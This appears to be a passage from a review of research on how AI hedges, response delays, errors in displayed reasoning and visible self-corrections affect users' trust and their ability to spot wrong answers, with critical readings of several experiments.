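The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 adults in the United Kingdom, who took the Helper's point of view. For each placement, participants estimated how likely it was that the Worker had chosen the intended piece and rated how confident the Worker sounded. They then chose whether to proceed, undo the move, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. About 36% of the placements were right. Each participant saw one of five versions of the exchanges, all with the same placements.

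| What participants saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Worker's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |
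| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points |

Participants who read the original message could not tell right placements from wrong ones at all. A precise description of the chosen piece helped a good deal even without a hedge, because participants could compare it with what the Helper had asked for. To create the accurate hedges, the researchers used the right answers to mark about half of the wrong placements. Participants who read these hedges decided about as well as those who could see the board. No real product could use this method, since a system that had the right answers could give those instead.

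The realistic version used the model's own uncertainty. In a separate request, the researchers asked the model for the probability that each of the 24 pieces was the intended one, and they added a hedge whenever the probabilities were spread widely enough. They set the threshold so that hedges would appear on about half the turns. These hedges used the same wording as the accurate ones, and the Worker sounded about equally unsure to participants in both groups.

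The effect is easier to follow when each kind of placement is compared with the same placements in the group that saw only the description:

| Placement | Accepted with the description alone | Accepted in the group with hedges |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate hedges** | | |
| Wrong, with a hedge | 59% | 34% |
| Wrong, without a hedge | 51% | 37% |
| Right, without a hedge | 79% | 74% |
| **Hedges based on the model's uncertainty** | | |
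| Wrong, with a hedge | 57% | 41% |
| Right, with a hedge | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, without a hedge | 56% | 62% |
| Right, without a hedge | 69% | 72% |

The fall from 59% to 34% was statistically significant, but the small fall on right placements was not. In the realistic version, the fall from 57% to 41% was not significant either. The most striking drop, from 87% to 49%, comes from only 13 placements, and Poelitz and colleagues did not report a separate test of it. In overall discrimination, the realistic hedges were clearly worse than the accurate hedges. The evidence that they were worse than the plain description, which had no hedges, is weaker because that difference was not significant.

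Realistic hedges had little net effect on the number of correct decisions, even though 29 of the 42 placements that carried them were wrong. A participant who judged all 42 would on average have accepted about five fewer wrong placements and about five fewer right ones. By the rule of more than half, the hedges should have improved decisions, but that rule assumes that a hedge has the same effect on right and wrong placements. Acceptance fell more than twice as far on the right ones. It may have started higher for them because their descriptions matched the Helper's instruction, which left more room for it to fall. If so, the hedge led people to doubt placements they had good evidence for.

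Of the 42 hedges, 29 (69%) were on wrong placements, but about 64% of all placements were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well. On the turns used in the study, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right placements from wrong ones. The realistic hedges were therefore close to random, like those in the medical experiment, but in that experiment the hedges seem to have helped. The difference may be that people with medical questions could search the web, while the participants here had only the Worker's words to rely on.

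First-person hedges raised accuracy in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, so Poelitz and colleagues are not quite right to say that hedges there lowered acceptance without improving accuracy.

Acceptance of errors without hedges rose from 56% to 62% in the realistic version, perhaps because people took the absence of a hedge as a sign that an answer was safe. But it fell from 51% to 37% in the group with accurate hedges, possibly because those participants could see from the descriptions that the hedges were justified and so examined the other placements more closely too. Both changes are small for groups of about 42 people, and they point in opposite directions, so the experiment does not establish that missing hedges cause false reassurance.

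The models' uncertainty was a poor guide partly because it reflected only some of the causes of error. Poelitz and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and two later OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When the instructions became vaguer, the models' uncertainty rose along with their errors. When the researchers added pieces that resembled the target, errors rose from 19% to 50% but uncertainty barely moved. The models tended to shift most of their probability to one wrong look-alike, when they should have spread it across several candidates. A system that hedges when its probabilities are widely spread will not flag such errors. The assistant that took 10% off the delivery charge might have settled on one misreading of the discount in the same way, with high confidence in £513.

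Adding a hedge whenever uncertainty was above its median would have flagged 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, depending on the model and on whether it saw the pieces as images or text. It would also have flagged 41% to 48% of the right ones. Between 38% and 53% of the hedged placements would have been wrong, which is around or below the level at which hedges improve decisions. Without this rule, the models almost never hedged. When they saw images, they asked for clarification on 3.5% to 16.7% of the turns, and general expressions of doubt made up less than 1%.

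Participants in this study judged recordings, so they never saw what their choices would have led to. Many who didn't accept a placement chose to ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. In a live puzzle, either response would take a message or two, so doubting a correct placement would do less harm than rejecting it outright.

Participants also rated the smoothness of the exchange on a scale of 1 to 5. Those who saw the original message rated it 4.08, compared with 3.29 for those who saw accurate hedges and 3.00 for those who could see the board. People were most satisfied with the original message, although they accepted nearly four out of five errors when they saw it. Choosing a display by customer satisfaction would therefore have led a company to the one that produced the worst decisions.

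### Delay as a sign of doubt

A pause can also suggest hesitation, even in an answer with no hedge. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants in total. People judged an algorithm's slow predictions to be less accurate than its fast ones, and were less willing to rely on them. The effect was the reverse for human predictions. In the first two studies, about students' academic success and product sales, participants only read that a prediction had come "immediately" or "after a long pause", and the effects on perceived accuracy were small.

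People took slowness as a sign of effort in both humans and algorithms. Efendić and colleagues argue that effort counts in a person's favour, but not an algorithm's, because people consider prediction hard for humans and easy for algorithms. By the same logic, a delay should look better on tasks that people consider hard for a machine. This might explain why *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better*, a Neuroscience News report, raises the opposite worry about current AI models, that users may equate a long wait with quality and place undue trust in slower systems.

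A delay may also give people time to think. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) report that people judged an algorithm's accuracy better when it took longer to respond. A pause of equal length before every answer can't warn users which answers are doubtful, but it may still give them time to form their own view.

### Hedges in everyday conversations

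Participants in experiments know that someone is studying how they judge the answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for similar effects in two collections of real chatbot conversations. They started with 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's next message, and kept the 368,644 in which the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model sorted the users' messages into three groups: checking (asking for a source or confirmation), challenging (disputing the answer or offering a correction), and accepting (carrying on without doing either).

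Users checked answers slightly more after a hedge. After controlling for factors such as topic, answer length and model, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher when an answer contained a hedge, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. In conversations about technical help, the ratio of checking to accepting was 8% higher, but the ratio of challenging to accepting was 14% lower. A person fixing a computer can often act on a doubtful answer, for example by asking which of two settings the assistant meant.

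These differences are small, and hedges may not have caused them. Models probably hedge more on difficult questions, and users may ask more follow-up questions about difficult topics however the answer is worded. The logs also miss any checking done elsewhere, because they record only what users wrote to the chatbot. A user who read a hedge, searched the web and then carried on would count as accepting the answer, and web searches became more common after first-person hedges in the medical experiment. Nor do the logs show which answers were right, so even a large rise in checking would not show that users were checking the answers that needed it.

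Hedges may also be too common to show users which answers are doubtful. In the public conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, 62% of answers contained wording that Biswas and Lin counted as uncertain. Users who see hedges in most answers can't check them all, and have little reason to check one hedged answer rather than another.

Biswas and Lin also examined answers that came with a reasoning trace. When users were looking for information, traces were associated with more challenges relative to checks. Overall, though, traces were associated with relatively more challenges in one collection and relatively more checks in the other. The collections covered different systems and users, and a trace's presence in the record doesn't prove that the user read it. If users did read the traces, they may have challenged more because a trace contains specific steps, and a user who spots a wrong one can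 dispute it without first asking for a source.

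## Errors in the displayed reasoning

An error in the displayed reasoning gives users something specific to object to, unlike a hedge, which signals only that something may be wrong. The error can affect their trust only if they read the step that contains it, notice it and decide that it matters. They may then lose some trust in the answer, the whole system or both.

Many users will not notice the mistake. The customer buying 12 chairs might not read the working at all. If they check only the arithmetic, they will probably become more confident in the wrong total, because every sum is correct and the mistake is in what the discount covers.

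### Reading the steps and finding the flaw

There is little evidence on how often people read an AI system's reasoning when nobody asks them to. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that eight of nine participants review reasoning traces sometimes or often, but the researchers deliberately recruited people who knew such models well. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each judged eight answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Four of the answers included links to sources, and 189 participants never clicked on one. Reading a few lines takes less effort than following a link, so more people probably read the reasoning than check the sources. But participants in experiments have the reasoning in front of them and know they will have to answer questions about it, so they probably detect more errors than ordinary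 users do.

Users who do read the steps must also be able to recognise a flaw. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until they checked the sources. Someone who doesn't know how big a Go board is can't find that error by following the calculation.

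Expertise seems to help for the same reason. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified birds with AI support. Deliberately incorrect explanations lowered their accuracy, particularly among non-experts, who were presumably less able to see that an explanation didn't fit the bird. The format of the reasoning matters too. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) report that participants more often mistook correct reasoning for incorrect when it was shown in the formats they preferred.

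### Errors that people report and errors they miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how many people notice different kinds of error. Each of their 800 participants saw one social situation, in an image and a short text, along with an AI model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either clean or contained one of these errors:

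- An omission leaves out a premise or step that the verdict depends on.
- A contradiction denies something that the reasoning has already claimed, or draws a conclusion that conflicts with the earlier steps.
- A hallucination adds a detail that appears in neither the image nor the text.

Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and indicated whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

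| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Contradictions and hallucinations lowered trust in the system by about a point, and omissions lowered it by about a third of a point. Participants also reported errors in 15.5% of the reasoning that had no planted errors, so some of the omissions they seemed to detect probably reflect general suspicion. They could answer only yes or no, so a yes could also have referred to something other than the planted error.

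Omissions are hard to notice because nothing on the screen draws attention to them. Park and colleagues suggest that readers may also assume a missing step was too obvious to mention. Readers would sometimes be right, since people often leave out obvious steps. But omissions are the error readers miss most often, and they may also be the one readers encounter most often, since they were the most common error in the reasoning that the researchers collected from six AI models.

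It might help to tell readers what to look for. When the researchers gave a model the same general question that participants had answered, it found 31% of the omissions. With definitions of the error types, it found 79%, without more false alarms. With a prompt to look specifically for missing premises, it found 90%, but it also reported errors in half of the error-free reasoning. The researchers didn't test whether people respond to such instructions the same way.

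Trust was much lower among participants who reported an error. When the reasoning was flawed, those who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99 on average, and those who did not rated it at 3.12, close to the 3.23 for clean reasoning. If *d* is the share of people who report an error, average trust in flawed reasoning is

$$\text{trust} = 1.99\,d + 3.12\,(1-d)$$

This formula predicts 2.67 for omissions, 2.34 for contradictions and 2.37 for hallucinations, compared with actual ratings of 2.86, 2.33 and 2.22. The differences in ratings between kinds of error thus largely correspond to differences in how many people report them. But the formula only redescribes the same data, so it doesn't prove that noticing an error lowers trust. The researchers assigned the errors, so we can be fairly confident that the errors caused the lower averages. They only measured whether people noticed the errors,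 though, and people who notice errors may differ in other ways from people who don't.

### Right and wrong verdicts

One such difference is in the verdicts they saw, half of which differed from the scenario's label in its source collection. These labels reflect a consensus of annotators on moral questions, so "right" and "wrong" mean only agreement or disagreement with that consensus.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Trust, right verdict | Trust, wrong verdict |
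|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

When the reasoning contained no errors, a wrong verdict lowered trust by about 2.5 points, more than any reasoning error did. It also made people much more likely to report an error in the reasoning. People who reject a verdict may assume the reasoning behind it is faulty, or may report an error to express disagreement.

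If the groups were roughly equal in size, about 60% of the people who reported an error in flawed reasoning had seen a wrong verdict, compared with about 36% of those who reported none. This difference could account for 0.4 to 0.6 points of the 1.13-point gap in trust between them. Noticing the error may explain the rest, but so may scepticism, since sceptical people are more likely to look for errors and to give low ratings. A researcher could separate these explanations by highlighting the error for a random half of the participants.

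The mix of verdicts also makes unreported errors look less harmful than they were, because people who reported no error in flawed reasoning had seen fewer wrong verdicts than the group with clean reasoning. With clean reasoning and the same verdicts, their average trust would have been about 3.6 instead of 3.12. Some of them may have sensed that the reasoning was weak but been unwilling to call anything in it an error.

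Trust correlated much more closely with agreement with the verdict (0.82) than with reporting an error (−0.45). Park and colleagues describe trust and agreement as "decoupled" from error detection, which seems too strong given the second correlation.

The errors also made people slightly worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Average agreement was 3.3 points higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones when the reasoning was clean, but only 2.2 to 2.6 points higher when it was flawed. Errors lowered trust in the system by 0.7 to 1.4 points when the verdict was right but by no more than about half a point when it was wrong, probably because trust was already near the bottom of the scale. The researchers had put errors into the reasoning for right and wrong verdicts equally often, so an error did not indicate whether the verdict was right, much like the randomly placed hedges in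 the medical experiment. A real model's errors would be more useful to readers if its reasoning goes wrong more often when its verdict is wrong.

### A false step on the way to a right answer

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier research which found that when an AI system's decision is correct but its explanation is flawed, most people try to reconcile the explanation with the decision rather than immediately doubting the decision.

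In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people each enter six assigned factual questions and see a language model's answer to each, with a step-by-step rationale. Three rationales were correct and three contained a planted logical or factual flaw. In each set of three, one rationale ended with a sentence such as "I am confident in my reasoning", one ended with an admission of doubt, and one had no such cue.

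One question was whether Miami is a city on the American West Coast. The correct rationale stated that Miami is in Florida, on the Atlantic, that the West Coast consists of states on the Pacific, and that Miami is therefore not on the West Coast. The flawed rationale began by placing Miami in California, "one of the primary West Coast states". It continued with "Despite that", gave the city's actual location on the Atlantic, and reached the same conclusion.

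The first step puts Miami in California, which would make the answer yes. The second step contradicts this and leads to the correct answer, no, but the rationale never withdraws the first claim, which the argument doesn't need. A reader who knows where Miami is can accept the answer and still think less of the system for the error. Readers who don't know can judge the rationale only by the conflict between its two claims.

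Some participants said they liked it when an AI system corrected itself, but the flawed rationale isn't a proper self-correction because it contains no acknowledgment of the mistake.

Sun and colleagues don't say whether all the answers were right, but their method implies that they were. They took one answer to each question from a fact-checking dataset and prepared a correct and a flawed rationale for it, so only the rationale changed. If the dataset was accurate, participants were wrong whenever they rejected an answer.

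| | Accepted the answer | Trust in the information (1 to 5) | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rationale** | | | | |
| Correct | 94% | 4.09 | 3.87 | 5.77 |
| Flawed | 86% | 3.81 | 3.64 | 5.47 |
| **Cue at the end** | | | | |
| None | 91% | 3.97 | 3.76 | 5.59 |
| Certain | 96% | 4.14 | 3.95 | 5.96 |
| Uncertain | 84% | 3.75 | 3.55 | 5.31 |

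The flaws lowered acceptance by eight percentage points, or about 16 additional rejections among the 204 answers with flawed rationales. They lowered trust in the system almost as much as trust in the information. Most people still accepted the answer. The researchers had avoided niche topics, and participants who already knew where Miami is had no reason to reject a correct answer about it. The same kind of flaw might lower acceptance and trust more on a subject where the reader depends on the system.

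An uncertain cue, a single sentence that added no facts, lowered acceptance by seven points compared with no cue, nearly as much as a false statement in the rationale did compared with a correct rationale. All the answers were correct, so doubting them was a mistake, even when the rationale was flawed. The paper doesn't report results for each combination of rationale and cue, so it's unclear whether admitting doubt makes people more forgiving of a flaw or lowers acceptance further.

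The paper also doesn't report how many participants noticed the flaws, although the researchers asked whether each rationale seemed correct. The eight-point fall in acceptance is an average over people who noticed and people who didn't. If two-thirds noticed and the others were unaffected, acceptance would have fallen by 12 points among those who noticed.

Sun and colleagues also varied when the rationale appeared. One group saw it with the answer, another after a short delay, and a third only after pressing a button. Acceptance was 89%, 95% and 88% in these groups, and none of the measures differed significantly between them. With only 22 or 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

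The paper's discussion section states that flawed rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale. The experiment can't support that claim because every answer had a rationale, though one group had to press a button to see it. The experiment also included no wrong answers, so it doesn't compare an error shown in the reasoning with a wrong answer given without explanation.

Participants' comments help explain why a reasoning error can reduce trust even when the answer is right. One said that the final answer "seemed more right" than the reasoning, and that the mismatch "made me more wary". Another said that they would not trust an answer if they saw something wrong in one of the steps, which would have led them to reject a correct answer about Miami.

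### When confident wording affects trust

Park and colleagues also varied how certain the reasoning sounded. They added words such as "might" and "possibly" to a hedged version, "likely" to a neutral version, and "definitely" and "obvious" to a confident version. Participants reported an error 50.4% of the time with the hedged wording, 47.0% with the neutral wording and 40.5% with the confident wording, a statistically significant effect. Average trust was 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 respectively, and these differences were not statistically significant.

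The percentages appear to include clean reasoning, so part of the fall may reflect fewer false alarms. But Park and colleagues found the largest effect on omissions, which suggests that confident wording also led people to miss real errors.

In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, a certain cue clearly raised trust in the information, by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with an uncertain cue. Judging by the spread of ratings in the moral experiment, an equally strong effect there would have been nearly 0.6 points, but the actual difference between confident and hedged wording was 0.14, so sample size doesn't explain why the results differ.

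The cues were very different. "I am not fully sure about my thinking process" is an explicit judgement of the system's own reasoning, and participants read it last, just before rating the answer. A few instances of "possibly" spread through a paragraph are much easier to overlook. Sun and colleagues also showed every participant all the cues, so people could compare a confident answer with a doubtful one, whereas each participant in the moral experiment saw only one kind of wording.

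The task may also have mattered. People who are unsure of a fact can reasonably treat the system's confidence as evidence, but on a moral question people usually have their own view. In the moral experiment, trust depended mostly on whether participants agreed with the verdict. Those participants had also just answered a question about errors, which may have distracted them from the tone. Neither experiment varied these differences separately, so any of them could be responsible. The wording of the trust questions is a less likely cause, because Sun and colleagues found an effect on trust in both the system and the information.

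Missed errors may still affect trust, even though the experiment found no clear effect of wording on trust. Participants reported errors about ten percentage points less often with confident wording than with hedged wording. Even if noticing an error lowers trust by the full 1.13 points, that difference would raise average trust by only 0.11 points, which is close to the observed difference of 0.14 and too small for the experiment to detect.

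### Contradictions that give a wrong answer away

So far, errors in the reasoning have done little to help people judge the answer. Kim and colleagues found more encouraging results. Their 308 participants answered yes-or-no and two-option questions, chosen because fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got them right. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half came with an explanation written by ChatGPT.

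Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. In another, it answered that skin contains more water than the lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third explanation described the platypus as the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, then mentioned the echidna as another.

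Participants agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers from the AI system, Theta, when its explanation was consistent and with 69.7% when it contradicted itself. In the remaining cases, they reached the right answer. Many still missed or disregarded the contradiction, but 19 participants commented that they had disagreed with Theta because of it.

This comparison has some weaknesses. The contradictions arose by chance and affected only three questions, and people may have found those questions easier for other reasons. The researchers had also asked ChatGPT to explain why a particular wrong answer was correct, which may produce more contradictions than an ordinary mistake does.

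Agreement with wrong answers that had no explanation averaged about 73%. According to the paper's introduction, people relied less on wrong answers with contradictory explanations than on those without explanations, but a gap of three or four points could easily be chance. In this experiment, an exposed contradiction mostly cancelled the extra persuasiveness of an explanation, but it did not clearly make people more sceptical than they were of an unexplained wrong answer.

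In both the Brazil and Miami examples, a step in the reasoning conflicts with the answer. The population figures for Brazil were accurate and the answer was wrong, whereas in the Miami example the claim about California was false and the answer was right. Readers who notice a conflict therefore can't rely on rejecting the answer and have to find out which part is wrong. For Brazil they could do this by dividing one figure by the other, but for Miami they needed a map or some general knowledge.

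How well that rule works overall depends on how often contradictions accompany right answers and how much harm they do in those cases. Kim and colleagues could not measure this harm, because none of their 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction. They suspect that such cases arise less often naturally, but their sample is too small to rule out a rate of one in five. Puduppully and colleagues found invalid reasoning traces behind nearly a third of their small models' right answers on the hardest problems, although many of those flaws were not contradictions.

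Suppose that visible errors lower acceptance of right answers by 8 points, as in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, and acceptance of wrong answers by 13.6 points, as in the other experiment. They would then increase the number of correct decisions if more than about 37% of the answers they accompany were wrong. This figure is only an illustration, because the two tasks were quite different, but it suggests that a visible error can be useful even when the answer it accompanies is more likely to be right than wrong, provided that readers react more strongly to errors that accompany wrong answers.

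Participants in the main experiment could not investigate further because they got only one response to each question and no replies to follow-up questions. In the preliminary study with ChatGPT, people who noticed a contradiction often asked more questions. One participant wanted to know whether Tesla had released its first car before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006, and the participant reached the right answer after three more rounds of checking individual facts. Users who can follow up can check an answer when they see an error, instead of having to accept or reject it immediately.

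### Errors that leave no impression

The errors that clearly reduced trust in these experiments conflicted with something the reader could see or already knew. Contradictions conflicted with another step or the answer, hallucinations with the image, and the claim about California with common knowledge, whereas an omission doesn't conflict with anything on the screen.

Readers who don't notice a flaw in the reasoning have no reason to trust the system less because of it. They may even trust it more than if they had seen only the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) cites studies in which showing an explanation raised people's trust in an AI system's recommendations, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) describes how a poor explanation from a language model can alert people to a wrong answer, while one that looks credible can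 persuade them to accept it. In that study, people who trusted the AI more performed worse.

Theta's consistent explanations seem to have worked in this way. Like the contradictory ones, they supported false answers, but they contained no sign that the answers were false.

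## Visible self-correction and backtracking

When a system corrects itself on screen, the user doesn't have to find the error. The user may then conclude either that the system has probably made other mistakes, or that it can find its own mistakes and has probably corrected the rest.

Both can be true of the same system, and what matters to the user is how many errors remain after the corrections. If *e* is the share of answers that a system first gets wrong, and *c* is the share of those errors that it then corrects, the share of answers that stay wrong is

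$$\text{errors left} = e(1-c)$$

When users see an AI system correct itself, they have reason to raise their estimates of both how often it makes mistakes and how often it fixes them. Suppose a customer had assumed that an assistant gets 10% of its answers wrong and never corrects them. A correction might persuade them that it initially gets 20% wrong but fixes 60% of those. They should then expect 8% of its final answers to be wrong and trust it slightly more. If they think it fixes only 40%, they should expect 12% to be wrong and trust it slightly less.

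How much users should adjust their trust after seeing a correction depends on how often good and bad systems produce corrections. In a hypothetical market, half of the assistants are careful and half are careless. The careful ones get 10% of answers wrong at first and correct 80% of those errors, while the careless ones get 30% wrong and correct 20% of the errors. A customer asks one question without knowing which kind of assistant they have.

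| What the customer sees | How often with a careful assistant | How often with a careless assistant | Chance that the assistant is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| An error that the assistant corrects | 8% | 6% | 57% |
| An error that the customer later discovers | 2% | 24% | 8% |

In this example, a customer should trust an assistant much more after a corrected error than after an uncorrected one, and about as much as after no error. With other figures, a customer should trust it less after a corrected error than after no error. If careful assistants made errors on only 5% of answers, most corrections would come from careless assistants, and a customer who saw one should put the chance that the assistant is careful at 40%. So corrections may raise or lower trust in an experiment, depending on whether they are compared with uncorrected errors or with error-free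 answers.

Other circumstances also affect trust. If someone else corrects the system, the user learns that it was wrong but not that it can find its own errors. A serious error is stronger evidence against a system than a trivial one. And a user who has already acted on the error may gain little from the correction, even if it suggests that the system may catch its errors in the future.

### Who makes the correction

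Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested whether it matters who corrects a chatbot's mistake. They recruited 120 people to talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a sociable chatbot that asked about their day and told them its favourite food. Drew then made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants rated how strongly they believed the claim and went back to small talk. One group then received a correction from Drew, another from a webpage, and a third from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

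| | Drew corrected itself | A webpage corrected Drew | Dr. Kerry corrected Drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew's trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.59 | 4.76 | 4.79 |
| Drew's expertise (1 to 7) | 5.52 | 4.78 | 4.72 |
| Fall in belief in the false claim (points) | 2.79 | 2.61 | 3.00 |
| Liking for Drew (1 to 7) | 6.25 | 6.18 | 6.07 |

The advantage for self-correction was statistically significant in the first two rows, while the differences in the last two rows were not. Participants found Drew more credible when it corrected itself, but they liked it about equally in all three groups and gave up the false claim about equally readily no matter who corrected it.

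Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction fixed the error "without damaging the chatbot's credibility". Their experiment can't establish this because they didn't measure trust before the error or without one. Participants rated Drew's trustworthiness only once, at the end, and every group saw both an error and a correction. If an error-free Drew would have scored higher than the self-correcting one, self-correction reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Sen and Lee acknowledge that some participants in the self-correction group did not fully regain their trust.

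A group that received no correction would also have been useful, although its ratings could easily have been misleading. The false claims were common misconceptions, so many participants would probably not have noticed them. They might have trusted Drew more than any other group did while still believing the claim about spinach.

The experiment does show that Drew scored about 0.8 points higher on credibility after correcting itself than after an outside correction. Some of that difference may have little to do with admitting a mistake. The correcting chatbot presented the claim, asked for the participant's reasoning, challenged it with evidence and invited the participant to reflect. In the self-correction group that chatbot was Drew, so participants had just seen it argue correctly about a health claim. Sen and Lee could have isolated this effect by adding a condition in which Drew debunked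 a myth it had not repeated.

Sen and Lee assigned 40 people to each group, but they appear to have analysed only 102 of the 120. The degrees of freedom in their statistical tests, which depend on the sample size, imply that total, and the correlations they report imply 33 people in the self-correction group, 33 in the expert group and 36 in the webpage group. Their account of the study doesn't explain the missing 18. The losses are fairly even across groups, which is reassuring, but they could still matter. If the seven people missing from the self-correction group had given Drew an average of 3 for trustworthiness, the group's score would have been 5.14, and more than half of its advantage would have disappeared.

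Comments from the self-correction group suggest that many participants drew the favourable conclusion. One said that Drew's willingness to check its statements "makes him appear more honest", and another that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". But the researchers had planned both the error and its correction, so Drew had learned nothing. Evidently, a planned correction can lead people to believe that a system is able to find mistakes. By contrast, one participant in the expert group decided that Drew had been friendly to cover up a lie.

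The experiment offers limited evidence on whether prior reliance matters. People who had believed the false claim more strongly changed their minds more, partly because those who barely believed it had little belief to lose. But the strength of their belief made no detectable difference to how much self-correction helped Drew's trustworthiness. Nobody had acted on the claim, though, and someone who had spent months eating spinach to treat an iron deficiency might give Drew less credit for admitting the mistake.

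Sen and Lee also argue that a correction works better when it comes from a chatbot the user has bonded with. In the self-correction group, people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their belief more (a correlation of 0.38). The correlation was close to zero in the other groups. The difference between the correlations in the self-correction and expert groups was only just significant (p = 0.045). The same test against the webpage group, which Sen and Lee do not report, gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the finding needs repeating.

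### Corrected typing errors

Bluvstein, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made the comparisons missing from Drew's experiment, but with much smaller mistakes. *Imperfectly Human* studied customer service agents that made typing errors. In one experiment, 518 people chatted with a scripted agent that asked them for personal details. For some people, the agent typed everything correctly. For others, it typed "helo" for "help" and "talking" for "taking", and either corrected each typo in its next message or left it uncorrected.

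Participants rated how human the agent seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.45 with no errors, 3.50 with uncorrected errors and 4.07 with corrected ones. Errors alone made almost no difference, but correcting them made the agent seem clearly more human.

Correcting the errors also made them easier to notice. When asked what typing errors the agent had made, 38% of the people who saw uncorrected errors answered wrongly, compared with 15% of those who saw corrected ones. Leaving out the people who answered wrongly did not change the results. A system that corrects itself therefore draws some users' attention to errors they would have missed, and these users may be comparing the correction with a performance that had seemed flawless.

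An agent that seems human is not necessarily trustworthy, and the evidence on whether correcting a typo makes it seem more helpful is mixed. In another experiment, 386 people watched an agent open a customer service chat. They expected it to be more helpful if it had typed "esle" and corrected this to "else" than if it had made no error (4.59 against 4.10 out of 7). The benefit was similar whether the researchers described the agent as a chatbot, as a human or as neither. In an earlier experiment, where people had a live conversation with an agent, the difference in helpfulness was smaller (4.91 against 4.70) and could easily have been chance.

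In a pilot study, 403 participants predicted that customers would be much less interested in dealing with an agent that made and corrected typing errors than with one that made none. Designers who rely on the same intuition may hide corrections that users would have tolerated.

However, the errors were harmless, and Bluvstein and colleagues caution that incorrect information might have a different effect. A typo like "esle" gives a customer no reason to doubt what the agent knows about phone contracts. It also suggests that a person is typing, which may be why it makes an agent seem human. But a language model that first writes that 12 × £45 is £520 has made an error in the work the customer wanted done.

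A correction that makes a system seem more human could also make users less watchful. Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial Normality* that minor errors seem more normal when they come from a humanlike agent, so users are less inclined to ask what caused them. Two experiments generally supported this account. Users remained satisfied with the agents, but users who don't ask why an error occurred are also less likely to work out where the next one will occur.

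### A robot that drops an egg

Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016), in *Believing in BERT*, studied a mistake in the task itself. A humanoid robot handed people polystyrene eggs and salt for a pretend omelette. Each of the 21 participants in the analysis worked with three versions of the robot and rated how much they would trust each one, from 1 to 5.

The first version worked silently and dropped nothing, and its average trust rating was 2.57. The second was also silent, but it dropped an egg and then tried the handover again in a different way. Its average rating was significantly lower, at 2.00. The versions differed only in the error and the attempt to correct it, so the attempt did not make up for the error.

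The repair was part of the trouble because it confused people. Almost all were surprised when the silent robot changed its method, and they had to adjust quickly to catch the next egg. A few still viewed the change favourably, and one participant said that the robot "seemed to be able to learn to be better".

The third version also dropped an egg and tried again, but it apologised, looked sad and said it would try something different. Its trust rating was 2.66, significantly higher than that of the silent robot that erred and not significantly different from that of the robot that made no error. Fifteen of the 21 participants chose it for the job, although it took about 50% longer to do the task. The other six chose the error-free robot.

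The apology and the robot's display of having noticed its mistake may not explain this version's result, because the robot also talked throughout the task. It asked participants whether they were ready for each item, and several people said they preferred this version because they knew what was coming next. Hamacher and colleagues did not include a talking robot that dropped nothing. That robot might have scored well above 2.66, which would mean that dropping the egg reduced trust in the talking robot too.

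Set side by side, the three experiments leave a good many gaps:

| | No error | Error, no correction | The system corrects itself | Someone else corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sen and Lee: trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Not tested | Not tested | 5.59 | 4.76 and 4.79 |
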